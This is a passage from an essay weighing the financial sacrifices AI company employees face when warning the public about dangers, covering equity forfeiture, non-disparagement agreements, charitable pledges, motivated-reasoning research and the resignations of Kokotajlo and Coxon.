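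OpenAI then told CNBC, as Quartz reported, that it had never taken away vested equity and never would, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. More than 500 people may have signed, according to an estimate that AIWI cites, and only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

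Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, but when he refused, he had every reason to think the money was gone. We should judge how much he was willing to give up by the loss he faced at that point.

An employee who refuses to sign a similar agreement today faces a smaller risk, at least at the companies that have made promises about it. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too, and said in July 2024 that it was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic full marks in January 2026 for stating that such contracts can't prevent employees from reporting safety problems. OpenAI and Google got 7 out of 10, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got zero. Even at a company with full marks, an employee who loses her job still loses her unvested shares, because the promise covers only what she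 may say.

Kokotajlo's refusal also led to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024. He organised it with Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group for free. Six of the thirteen signatories stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous ways to report danger, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish people who share confidential information about risks. If OpenAI had accepted the first request earlier, Kokotajlo would not have had to choose between $2 million in equity and the freedom to criticise the company.

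### Vested shares, unvested shares and future gains

An employee who warns might lose vested equity, lose unvested equity, or miss a later rise in the share price. Any of these could leave her poorer than if she had kept quiet, but she has better grounds for complaint about some than about others.

Vested equity is pay for work an employee has already done. If a company cancels it because she spoke up, as OpenAI threatened to do in its exit agreements, that is much like taking last year's wages back out of her bank account.

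Vested equity can also lose value without anyone taking it. Suppose the hidden test result comes out and Ana's shares fall by half. Until then, buyers were paying a price based on false information, and if the company is listed, insider-trading law would generally forbid her to sell while she knew the truth. She could never have honestly sold at the higher price. Ana is poorer than she expected, but she can't complain that the warning took away something she was entitled to. She has a better complaint if investors panic and the shares fall further than the facts justify, because then she also loses some of what they were really worth.

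Unvested equity is pay for work an employee hasn't done yet. If she leaves, she loses the shares but no longer has to do the work, and another company may pay her for her time. Suppose an engineer resigns halfway through a four-year grant and forfeits 2,400 shares, worth $199,200 at $83 each. If her next employer pays the same salary and gives her $120,000 in equity over the following two years, she is $79,200 worse off. If nobody will hire her, she loses all $199,200 as well as her salary.

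Why an employee leaves also matters. Coxon forfeited unvested shares when he chose to resign from Anthropic. An engineer whose company fires her to punish her for contacting a regulator was willing to keep working, so her complaint against the company is stronger. US courts haven't settled whether she could recover the shares.

Missing a future rise in the share price is the weakest ground for complaint. The price of a share already reflects what buyers expect it to be worth later, including the chance that it will soar. If an employee lost $1 million of listed shares and someone gave her $1 million in cash, she could buy the same shares back and benefit from any later rise. Adding the expected rise to the $1 million would therefore count the same money twice. Someone who lost OpenAI equity early on might still feel she had lost a hundred times its value, since The Decoder reports that shares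 bought seven years ago have risen more than a hundredfold.

This argument works less well for a private company. An employee can't buy replacement shares, and the price from the last staff sale may be badly out of date. An OpenAI employee could reasonably estimate what her shares would fetch at a listing in 2027, allowing for the chance that it goes badly or doesn't happen.

No company can promise its staff a rising share price, and Anthropic reportedly raises the possibility of a total loss in job interviews. According to Fore, it asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that he would not be happy. Someone who takes the job after answering that question can still be sorry to lose the money, but she was warned that it might happen.

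### What to compare the loss with

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. We could compare what an employee has after her warning with what she owned before it, what the company promised her, or what she would have if she had worked elsewhere.

Suppose an engineer has $2 million in vested equity and another $1.5 million that will vest over the next two years. She warns the public, and the company fires her and cancels all of it. She finds a job with the same salary and $500,000 in equity over those two years.

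Compared with what she owned, she has lost $2 million. Compared with what the company promised, she has lost $3 million, because she gave up $3.5 million and will get $500,000 from her new employer. Suppose an ordinary software job would have earned her $400,000 in equity by now and another $500,000 over the next two years. Compared with taking that job instead of joining the AI company, she is only $400,000 behind.

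In the cost test, C is the difference between two futures still open to her, one in which she speaks and one in which she stays silent. She would receive the full $3.5 million by staying silent, so her loss from speaking is $3 million, as long as she would otherwise keep her job and the shares would keep their value. She can no longer take the software job, so the $400,000 doesn't count.

The other two baselines are useful for different purposes. The $2 million she owned best measures what the company has taken from her, since she had finished earning it. The $400,000 helps explain why outsiders may have limited sympathy. A programmer at an ordinary firm could point out that even after losing everything the AI company gave her, she is not much worse off than he is. That is a fair point about her place in society, but it doesn't show that losing $3 million is easy. A lottery winner whose winnings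 are stolen has still suffered a loss, even if she is no poorer than she was before she won.

### Dollars lost, share of wealth lost and what is left

How large a sacrifice the loss would be depends on the employee's wealth as well as the dollar amount. A loss of $2 million would ruin most families but barely affect a billionaire.

If $2 million was 85 percent of what Kokotajlo's family had, the total was about $2.35 million, and losing the $2 million would have left them with about $350,000. Suppose that Ana and Chen each lose 85 percent of their wealth too, and that their equity is all they own.

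| | Before | Lost | Left | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20 million | $17 million | $3 million | 85% |
| Kokotajlo's family | $2.35 million | $2 million | $350,000 | 85% |
| Chen | $600,000 | $510,000 | $90,000 | 85% |

In dollars, Ana loses 8.5 times as much as Kokotajlo's family and 33 times as much as Chen. Dollars are the right measure for an insurer or a court deciding how much compensation someone is owed. But Ana's sacrifice hardly seems 33 times as great as Chen's, since Ana still has $3 million and Chen has $90,000 and a family to support.

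The share of wealth lost does better. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth improves her life by the same amount, so that going from $50,000 to $100,000 is as good for one person as going from $5 million to $10 million is for another. The mathematical form of this assumption is logarithmic utility, in which a person with wealth w has well-being ln(w). The sacrifice is then

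ln(wealth before) − ln(wealth after) = ln(wealth before ÷ wealth after).

Someone who loses 85 percent of her wealth keeps 0.15 of it, so her loss on a logarithmic scale is ln(1/0.15), or about 1.9, whether she started with $20 million or $600,000. Doubling her wealth would add ln(2), or about 0.7, so she loses the equivalent of between two and three doublings.

But the two losses are equal only if every doubling matters equally. Many people would say that going from $50,000 to $100,000, which might pay for a deposit on a home, matters far more than going from $5 million to $10 million. Suppose each doubling is worth half as much as the one before it, as it is if well-being is −1/w. Kokotajlo's loss would then be 8.5 times as great as Ana's, even though hers is 8.5 times as great in dollars.

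The equality also depends on leaving out future earnings. Suppose that Ana and Kokotajlo's family could each expect to earn another $2 million over the rest of their careers. If we count those earnings as wealth, his family would go from $4.35 million to $2.35 million, and Ana from $22 million to $5 million. Under logarithmic utility, their losses are now about 0.6 and 1.5, so Ana's sacrifice looks more than twice as great. Because including future earnings changes the comparison this much, the measure is a weak basis for saying that two people have sacrificed equally.

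A better measure of the loss is what each person has left. Financial advisers often suggest that a retired person can spend about 4 percent of her savings each year without running out. On that rule, Ana's remaining $3 million would give her $120,000 a year, and she would never need to work again. Kokotajlo's $350,000 would provide about $14,000 a year, so his family would still need to earn a living but would have substantial savings to fall back on. Chen's $90,000 might support three people in San Francisco for about a year.

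But we can't measure a loss only by what the person has left. Someone with $10,000 in the bank who spends $10 posting documents to a regulator has little left, but the $10 hardly changed that. We also have to ask what the loss itself takes away. Losing $510,000 could leave Chen unable to house his family while he looks for work. Losing $17 million takes away Ana's chance to buy a second house, or to give large sums to her children or to charity, but nothing she needs to live well.

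The best support for a moral complaint is how badly off the loss would leave the employee, because an employee who says a duty asks too much has to be able to say so to the people she would leave unwarned. If Chen tells them that speaking up would leave his child without a home, they can see why he hesitated, even if they think he should have spoken. If Ana tells them that she would have been down to her last $3 million, they are unlikely to be moved, even if she adds that this was a loss of 85 percent. The percentage is better evidence of how seriously someone takes a danger, because few people would risk 85 percent of what they own over a worry they didn't sincerely hold.

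In the comment where he gave the 85 percent figure, Kokotajlo added that his family was doing fine and asked readers not to worry about them. Judged by what they would have had left, he was probably right. The loss would have been an enormous share of his wealth, but his family would still have been better off than many households that have never owned stock.

Ana might object that she has planned her life around $20 million. If she has taken out a large mortgage on a house or promised to pay for her brother's medical treatment, a fall to $3 million could do more damage than it would to someone without those commitments. This objection is good when other people depend on her promise, so the cost of the treatment should count among her losses. It is weaker when she could sell the house and buy a cheaper one.

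Judging people by what they have left can also be unfair to those who save. Suppose two colleagues each sold $5 million of shares last year, and one saved the money while the other spent it all on private jets and parties. If both would now lose their jobs by speaking, the spender has much less to fall back on, so she seems to have the better excuse for staying silent. But it would be perverse if employees could shrink their duty to warn by wasting their money. Losing her job may hurt the spender more, but the saver can reasonably reply that her colleague had the same $5 million and the same chance to prepare.

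## Whether high pay strengthens the duty

A critic might say of Ana, "She took $20 million to build this thing, so the least she can do is tell us it's dangerous." The complaint could be about how rich she is, where the money came from, what she agreed to in exchange for it, or her stake in the company. Each has different implications for how much she must give up.

### Wealth

The simplest version of the argument is that Ana is rich. The same loss does less damage to a rich person's life, so a loss that excuses Ben might not excuse her.

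That is true of wealth Ana would keep after speaking, but she stands to lose most of her money. We can compare her with two colleagues, assuming that all three would also lose $200,000 in salary.

| | Safe savings | Shares lost by warning | Left after warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague with no shares | $1 million | None | $800,000 |
| Ana | $1 million | $19 million | $800,000 |
| Colleague who sold her shares last year | $20 million | None | $19.8 million |

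Ana ends up exactly as well off as the colleague with no shares, but she has lost $19 million more. Her shares can't make losing them easier to bear. Wealth strengthens the duty of the colleague who sold, but that gives us no reason to think Ana's $19 million in shares strengthens hers.

The argument also applies to wealth from any source. A retired dentist with $20 million who came across the test report would have as strong a duty as the colleague who sold. People who resent the pay at AI companies usually have a more specific objection.

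### Profiting from a wrong

Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, imagines four women who each own a quarter of an island. Each needs 200 kilos of its only crop to get through the year. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the others do just enough to grow 200. The laziest secretly tries to divert an underground river towards her own land but makes a mistake. The mistake kills her and dries out her land and one neighbour's, while her other neighbour is surprised to harvest 400 kilos.

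The ruined neighbour will die unless someone gives her 200 kilos. The hard worker can most easily spare it, but Butt finds it objectionable to make her give it just for that reason. The lucky neighbour did nothing wrong either, but her extra crop came from the event that ruined the victim. Butt concludes that benefiting from an injustice can give someone a special responsibility to help, as can the grounds David Miller had already listed, such as having caused the problem or being able to fix it.

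Applied to Ana, the argument has four premises:

1. The company is wronging people by hiding a danger from them.
2. Ana's shares are worth more because of that wrong.
3. Someone who benefits from a wrong owes something to its victims.
4. Ana can give them part of what she owes by warning them.

The second premise is true of only part of her fortune. Suppose she has 241,000 shares at $83 each, and they would be worth $60 each if the test result were public. Concealing the result then adds $23 a share, or about $5.5 million, and she has no good claim to that money. The other $14.5 million is rightfully hers, unless building the model was wrong from the start.

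Philosophers dispute the third premise. Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing*, argue that innocent beneficiaries have this duty only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the harm. Buying cheap stolen bicycles keeps thieves in business, for example, but inheriting one from an uncle doesn't. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) also holds that benefiting without fault creates a strong requirement to give up the gain only if other factors are present. A former employee who only keeps her vested shares may therefore owe nothing. Ana fits Barry and Wiens's condition better, because she still takes pay to work on the model.

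What Ana knew also matters. When she chose to accept her shares, she had no idea that the company would hide a test. Until she saw the result, she benefited from the concealment unknowingly, like the lucky neighbour before the harvest. If she accepts more shares after that, she does so knowing that the concealment props up their price. The political philosopher Avia Pasternak thinks that people who could have refused such a benefit owe more than people who couldn't. Goodin and Pasternak, in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, add that even someone who can't avoid a benefit may do wrong by intending to profit from it. An employee can't stop her shares from rising, but she intends to profit if she decides to keep quiet until the lock-up ends and then sell at the peak price.

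Before the release, though, the model has harmed nobody. There are no "victims of injustice" yet in Butt's sense, meaning people who have been both wronged and harmed, and so there is no harm to repair. One could extend his view by saying that if Ana would owe people compensation after a disaster, she has a reason to help prevent it, especially since nobody can compensate the dead. But a colleague with no shares has a strong reason to prevent it too. At this stage, the benefit argument mainly shows that Ana can't count the $5.5 million as a sacrifice.

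### Pay for responsibility

People who knowingly accept extra pay for a burden should carry it. A deep-sea diver who takes triple pay because the work is dangerous, for example, can't refuse an ordinary dive on the grounds that it is dangerous. If part of an AI employee's pay is for taking responsibility, and that responsibility includes warning the public, she can't object that a warning requires personal sacrifice.

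Both conditions are doubtful. AI companies pay so much mainly because few people can do the work and rivals want to hire them. Their contracts are more likely to demand confidentiality than to mention warning the public. And if Ana's duty to warn came from her pay, her employer could release her from it, just as the diver's employer can call off the dive.

The duty also doesn't seem to depend on the size of the pay. A volunteer lifeguard has the same duty to rescue swimmers as a paid one, because both took the post and swimmers rely on them. If the duty depended on pay, a safety researcher who accepted a low salary to do more good would owe the public less than a better-paid colleague who came for the money.

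Still, high pay makes it fairer to ask someone to bear a financial loss. Suppose an engineer has earned $3 million more at an AI company than she could have elsewhere. If she warns the public and then spends a year out of work, the extra pay covers that year many times over. She has even less reason to complain if, like Anthropic's job candidates, she had to consider beforehand that her shares might become worthless.

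### Owning part of the company

A landlord has to deal with a dangerous balcony even if his agent let it rot, because he owns the building. If owners must answer for what they own, and equity makes an employee a part-owner, perhaps she must answer for the company's models.

But the landlord can order repairs, while an employee who owns shares has little control over the company. At Anthropic, the seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts 5 percent of the company at 846.8 million shares, so an employee with 241,000 shares owns about a seventy-thousandth of it. Millions of people own similar slivers of AI companies through their pensions,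 and nobody thinks they have a special duty to warn. Unlike Ana, they don't know about any hidden test, which suggests that her duty comes from her knowledge rather than her shares.

The argument is much stronger for founders. Sataua notes that an Anthropic founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how to cast the controlling votes. Giving away the money wouldn't end that founder's responsibility for what the company does.

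Shareholders accept that they may lose everything they put into a company, though the law generally protects them from losing more. An ordinary employee who keeps her shares accepts the same risk, so she has little to complain about if true information about the company's product makes them worthless. This reasoning applies to Ana's shares, but not to Ben's career or Chen's right to stay in the country.

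### A large stake as an excuse

One could also argue that a large stake weakens the duty. In Scheffler's test, C includes everything the employee would lose by speaking, so the more the company has promised her, the more good a warning must do before she has to give it.

If having to give up more pay weakened the duty to warn, a company could free its staff from their duties to the public by paying them more. Suppose a company offers an employee $1 million to keep quiet about a failed test, and when she hesitates it offers $10 million and then $100 million. She gives up more each time she refuses. Her silence would be easier to understand at $100 million than at $1 million, but no more permissible.

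Unlike a bribe, a severe enough threat to Chen's family might change what he has to do. So it matters whether losing equity is more like turning down a bribe or suffering a threatened punishment. Cancelling vested shares is a punishment, because the employee had already earned them. Money from a share price that depends on a test staying hidden is more like a bribe, because the employee gets it only if people don't find out. Unvested shares are harder to classify, but they become a bribe if the company lets the employee keep earning them only while she stays quiet.

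C should therefore leave out rewards for silence, which make up about $5.5 million of the $19 million Ana might lose. The remaining $13.5 million or so still counts, though for less than the dollar figure suggests.

### Giving the money away

The stake might weaken the duty if the employee plans to give the money away. LessWrong users discussed this possibility in Kokotajlo's case after one of them, simeon_c, suggested raising funds to repay Kokotajlo for some of what he had given up.

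Staying silent can save far more lives than speaking. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million by speaking and would otherwise donate all of it, and that a good malaria charity saves one life for every $5,000. Her donation would save 400 lives, while Ana's statement, with its 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing 100,000 deaths, would save 20 on average. Speaking looked well worth the money when each life was valued at $10 million, but on these assumptions a charity can save a life for a two-thousandth of that.

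A warning compares better with the donation when the danger is greater or the warning is more likely to work. With the same 1 in 5,000 chance of working, a warning would match the 400 lives saved by the donation if the disaster would kill 2 million people. If the disaster would kill 100,000, the warning would need a 1 in 250 chance. If her employer added $3 to every $1 she gave, the donation would save 1,600 lives, and a warning with a 1 in 5,000 chance would match it only if the disaster would kill 8 million.

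She might not donate the money, though. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who warns that people's values can drift after they promise to give. But Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, expects Anthropic's staff to keep most of their promises. If the chance that she follows through is only one in four, the expected number of lives saved falls from 400 to 100. And if she sells shares at a price that depends on the test staying hidden, part of her donation comes at the buyers' expense.

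The comparison also holds only if she can't both warn people and give the money away. If a confidential report to a regulator would leave her shares intact, she can do both.

But suppose that only a public statement would work and the donation would save more lives. The people at risk might accept that as a reason for silence. If the danger in Ana's example is spread evenly over 8 billion people, her statement lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 400 million. Many people would happily give up that much safety to save 400 children from malaria.

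The people at risk would have a much stronger complaint if the danger were concentrated on them. Suppose an engineer helped build a model that will soon shut down the equipment at one hospital and kill 300 patients unless she speaks. If she kept quiet and donated $2 million, she could save 400 other people. The patients could object that she helped create the danger and that her gift does nothing for them. Similarly, a driver who has knocked down a cyclist can't leave him in the road to go and give blood, even if the blood will save two strangers.

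A strict consequentialist would answer that the children who die of malaria have just as strong a complaint if she speaks. Their deaths matter as much, but she didn't put them in danger. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* points out that under almost every version of the beneficiary principle, the beneficiary owes the duty to the victims. If so, she can't fulfill it by giving the money to someone else. The donation argument would also apply to an engineer who falsified a safety test for a $2 million bonus and gave the bonus away.

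An employee can reasonably choose to donate money rather than make a self-sacrificing gesture that would almost certainly fail, but a donation doesn't justify hiding a serious danger from people she could probably save.

### What AI company staff have pledged

Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme, in which the company gives $3 of stock for every $1 that longer-serving staff pledge and matches newer staff one for one. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock when the stock traded at about $95 a share, and that the company would add $53 billion in matching donations. At the IPO price, the employees' pledges would be worth about $20 billion, or roughly 9 percent of the $232.5 billion in options and RSUs that staff held.

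Charities will have to wait for most of the money. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Some may then use donor-advised funds, accounts in which the money already belongs to charity but can sit for years before a working charity gets any. The founders have separately pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, but those pledges are revocable, according to the company's filing.

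In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion. The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket* says that some of those who sold the maximum put their remaining shares in donor-advised funds. In November, OpenAI told staff that they could again donate eligible equity directly. Some had waited about 18 months to do so, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025).

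A binding pledge to charity changes who bears the loss when an employee gives a warning. Suppose Ana has pledged half of her $20 million in company shares, and the company will add three times as many shares as she gives. If her warning halves the share price, she loses $5 million and the charities lose $20 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $10 million herself. The pledge weakens her personal excuse for silence, but she can say that more people depend on the share price.

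Some donors may feel they are paying for safety, since part of the money could go to organisations that study or test AI models. METR, one of the best known of these, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major risk decisions. Even a testing group that took Ana's money wouldn't learn about the hidden result unless somebody told it.

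### Pay that makes leaving hard

An employee who has built her life around high pay may truthfully say she can't afford to lose it. How much this excuses her depends partly on whether she could have foreseen the problem. In England, a man who joins a criminal gang when he should have foreseen that its members might threaten him can't later plead duress. Taking a job at an AI company isn't like joining a gang, but people can still be responsible for putting themselves in a position where it's hard to do the right thing.

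Someone who joined a small start-up in 2021 could hardly have known that her options would make her a multimillionaire, but an applicant today has had plenty of warning. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* mentions that financial incentives can make it harder to think objectively about risks, and advises people who take such jobs to be truly willing to leave. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, tells employees to quit even though the money will be hard to give up.

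But it would be too harsh to ignore every loss that an employee could have avoided. If she can pay her mortgage only with next year's shares, her children will lose their home if she forfeits them, whether or not she was foolish to buy it. It seems fairer to count what she would have lost if she had prepared sensibly, plus any further losses to dependants who had no say. The colleague who spent $5 million on private jets and parties would then have no better excuse for staying silent than the one who saved it.

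High pay makes sensible preparation much easier, which may be the clearest way it adds to an employee's duties. Suppose an engineer takes home $210,000 a year and spends $110,000. After two years she has saved $200,000, enough to live on for almost two years without a job. If she had spent everything she earned, she would need her next pay cheque as badly as Ben does. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists such savings among the advantages of working at an AI company, because they let people take risks later.

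Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to work on how its Claude models should behave, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he planned to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments at a level that would let him comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose their value. He admitted that the equity might still distort his incentives. A commenter asked why he was taking equity at all, and said a basic precaution for someone in his job would be to avoid standing to lose huge sums if he found that a model was unsafe.

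Refusing equity is the safest course, but it could also mean giving up the savings that make it easier to leave. An employee can get much of the benefit of both refusing equity and having savings by selling vested shares whenever the company allows it and keeping the money in something unrelated to AI. She has to sell before she learns of a hidden danger, or she would be passing her loss on to a buyer who doesn't know about the danger.

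She should also be careful about what she signs when she joins. Kokotajlo refused the exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted at the start. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company has to protect its designs and its customers' data. But in the discussion that simeon_c started, one user objected to agreements that conceal their own existence or are so broad that people can hardly talk about the company.

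An applicant with several offers can insist on a written exception for reporting serious dangers. Someone with only one offer has less bargaining power. She may do more good by asking for the exception, taking the job even if the company refuses, as long as the other terms still let her go to a regulator, and saving enough to leave. If every careful applicant walks away, the company will fill its jobs with people who accept any terms.

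## Whether a financial stake distorts an employee's judgment

An engineer with savings and a good contract can speak up without financial hardship, but that helps the public only if she recognises danger. Ana might dismiss the hidden test result as a fluke because she owns shares, even if she never consciously thinks about them.

### Conflict of interest and motivated reasoning

Michael Davis, who proposed the complicity account of whistleblowing, also wrote an influential definition of a conflict of interest. By his definition, a person has a conflict of interest if others rely on her to use her judgment on their behalf and she has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if he gets every decision right. Ana has one if she helps to decide whether a model is safe and owns shares that would lose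 value if it were unsafe.

A conflict of interest can do damage through motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want to be true by judging the evidence unevenly, usually without noticing. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes people as asking whether they *can* believe a welcome claim but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed how a personal stake can affect judgment in a 1992 study that asked students to test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who thought no change meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

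An engineer can treat a safety test in the same way. Suppose the test passes a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If she accepts a pass at once but reruns a failure up to twice, in case something went wrong, a dangerous model will pass 49 percent of the time. She may have an honest technical reason for each rerun, but she makes the mistake of never looking for a reason to rerun a pass.

An employee's stake could affect every estimate in the cost test. In the earlier example, Ana's public statement would save lives worth an expected $200 million and lose her $19 million, a ratio of more than ten to one. Suppose her shares lead her to halve her estimates of the danger and of the chance that a warning would work, and to double her estimate of her own loss. The ratio falls to about 1.3 to one, and even a small multiplier for her own interests would then let her keep quiet. None of these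 errors would look outrageous on its own, since nobody can say whether a public statement has a 2 percent or a 1 percent chance of working.

An employee may overestimate how much a loss would hurt her, even without a motive to do so. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors expected that being refused tenure, a permanent academic post, would make them unhappy for years. But people who had been refused tenure in the previous five years were about as happy as those who had got it. Most of them could still find work, though, so the finding is less reassuring for someone whose whole industry might refuse to hire her.

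### People assigned to a side

The best evidence that interests change beliefs comes from experiments that randomly assign people an interest. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews several on self-serving bias, the tendency to think that whatever suits oneself is fair or true. Students negotiated over a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly made each student the plaintiff or the defendant, gave both sides the same documents, and paid a bonus for correctly guessing what the judge awarded.

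The students playing the plaintiff guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the defendant, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. In another group, students read the documents before learning which side they were on. The gap fell to about $7,000, and 6 percent of the pairs failed to settle. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how the students read the evidence, which is why Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Like the students in the first group, Ana already knows her stake when she reads the test result, because she knows she owns the shares.

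They found something similar among people with real jobs at stake. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania listed the districts they considered comparable to their own, teachers in the districts the unions chose earned about $700 a year more than teachers in the districts the boards chose.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested whether people who argue for one side believe what they say or only pretend to. Participants valued a company that was up for sale, some as the buyer or seller and others as an auditor working for one of them. They also gave private estimates, with a reward for accuracy. These estimates still favoured their own side, so the participants apparently believed their biased valuations.

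These experiments used small sums and mostly students, but *Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, found a similar effect in skilled debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The debaters' factual beliefs and confidence both moved towards the side they had to argue for. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

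None of the participants owned equity. But if people adopt the view of a side assigned to them an hour earlier by a researcher or a coin toss, engineers are probably influenced by a company they chose, work at every day and partly own.

### Employees with a stake

*Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, found that companies accused of misreporting their finances had granted more stock options to ordinary employees during the period of misreporting. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

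This fits the idea that options keep employees quiet, but doesn't prove it. Companies that grant many options may differ in other ways, such as growing faster or treating their staff better, and the study can't include frauds that nobody discovered. Even if options do keep employees quiet, they might have known about the fraud and chosen the money.

A study of bankers comes closer to showing what people with a stake believe. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked at the homes bought and sold by 400 managers who worked with mortgage-backed investments just before the 2008 financial crisis. If the managers had known that house prices would collapse, they should have sold their own homes or put off buying. They did neither, and some groups bought especially aggressively. Cheng, Raina and Xiong infer that the managers didn't see the crash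 coming. Their pay may not be the reason, since many people with no stake in mortgages also expected prices to keep rising.

Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz found a similar optimism at Google, where they analysed markets in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. The bets leaned towards outcomes that were good for Google, especially on days when its share price was rising. Newly hired employees were among the optimists, so Ben may be biased even though he has no vested shares. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to bet alike, so five colleagues who agree that a model is safe may not have formed their opinions independently.

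No published study appears to have compared how AI company staff with and without equity judge the danger of their own models. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who think AI is safe may be more likely to join a company and keep their shares. Asking the same people before and after they sell would be more informative.

A large financial stake can make people less likely to reach conclusions that are bad for their wealth, but some still do. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, who held about $700,000 in OpenAI equity, left the company after eight months because he thought the leading AI companies were tremendously overvalued.

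### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that can improve itself and were gambling with people's lives. According to Stanciuc, he also said he was leaving the industry.

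He didn't accuse either company of faking its safety work. According to Stanciuc's summary, he argued that the work can't withstand competitive pressure, that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a rival would otherwise move faster, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

Some reports overstated his financial sacrifice. The headline of Mills's interview said that he "gave up his equity", and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that he gave up his Anthropic shares. But he never owned any, because Anthropic staff had to stay for six months before any equity vested and he left after four. He also kept his OpenAI equity.

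He did lose something by leaving when he did. Suppose, using an invented figure, that his grant was worth $4 million over four years. Two more months of work would have given him the first eighth of it, or $500,000. That is much more than two months' work usually pays, but missing the chance to earn it isn't the same as handing back $500,000 he had already earned.

Coxon's remaining OpenAI equity complicates the claim that he had nothing to gain, because he could profit from a scandal that damaged only Anthropic. But he criticised both companies in the same post, and the slowdown he wanted would probably reduce the value of both. His stake gave him a reason to say less about OpenAI, and he doesn't seem to have acted on it.

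Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. If he is right, this is a good example of motivated reasoning. The belief that "someone worse will build it if we don't" may be true, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job, because it implies that neither leaving nor speaking up would make a difference.

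Several journalists criticised Coxon for offering no evidence. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of managers ignoring a warning, and quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he hadn't revealed any non-public information about either company's practices.

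Krietzberg's description seems fair. A regulator who read the post would not have learned which model to inspect, and Coxon would not have met De George's requirement of documents that could convince an impartial observer. But internal documents can't settle whether AI will threaten humanity in four years, and publishing them could have broken his contract. Coxon also made one claim that others could check, that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Within a day Anthropic's Evan Hubinger confirmed that he believed this. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI.

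Forlini also complained that Coxon had suggested no new laws. Coxon had more specific proposals by 9 November, when he spoke to about 200 people at Stanford with the political scientist Rob Reich. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that Coxon wanted an international body to monitor AI chips and limit the training of new models to 5 percent of their computing power. He argued that AI companies, as financial entities, want to move as fast as possible and talk about slowing down only to keep their staff from leaving.

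Coxon seemed unsure how much his resignation had achieved. "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind," he said. He also told Reich that technically minded students had about a year left to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which is surprising advice from someone who had just resigned from one. He may think different people can do more good in different places, or he may be unsure that leaving was the most useful thing he could have done.

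### What a sacrifice proves

Forlini took Coxon's lost shares as a sign that he was "putting his money where his mouth is". That inference is sound, within limits, because few people who claim to be frightened will turn down a large sum two months before it arrives unless they mean it. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose most of his family's wealth was stronger evidence of sincerity.

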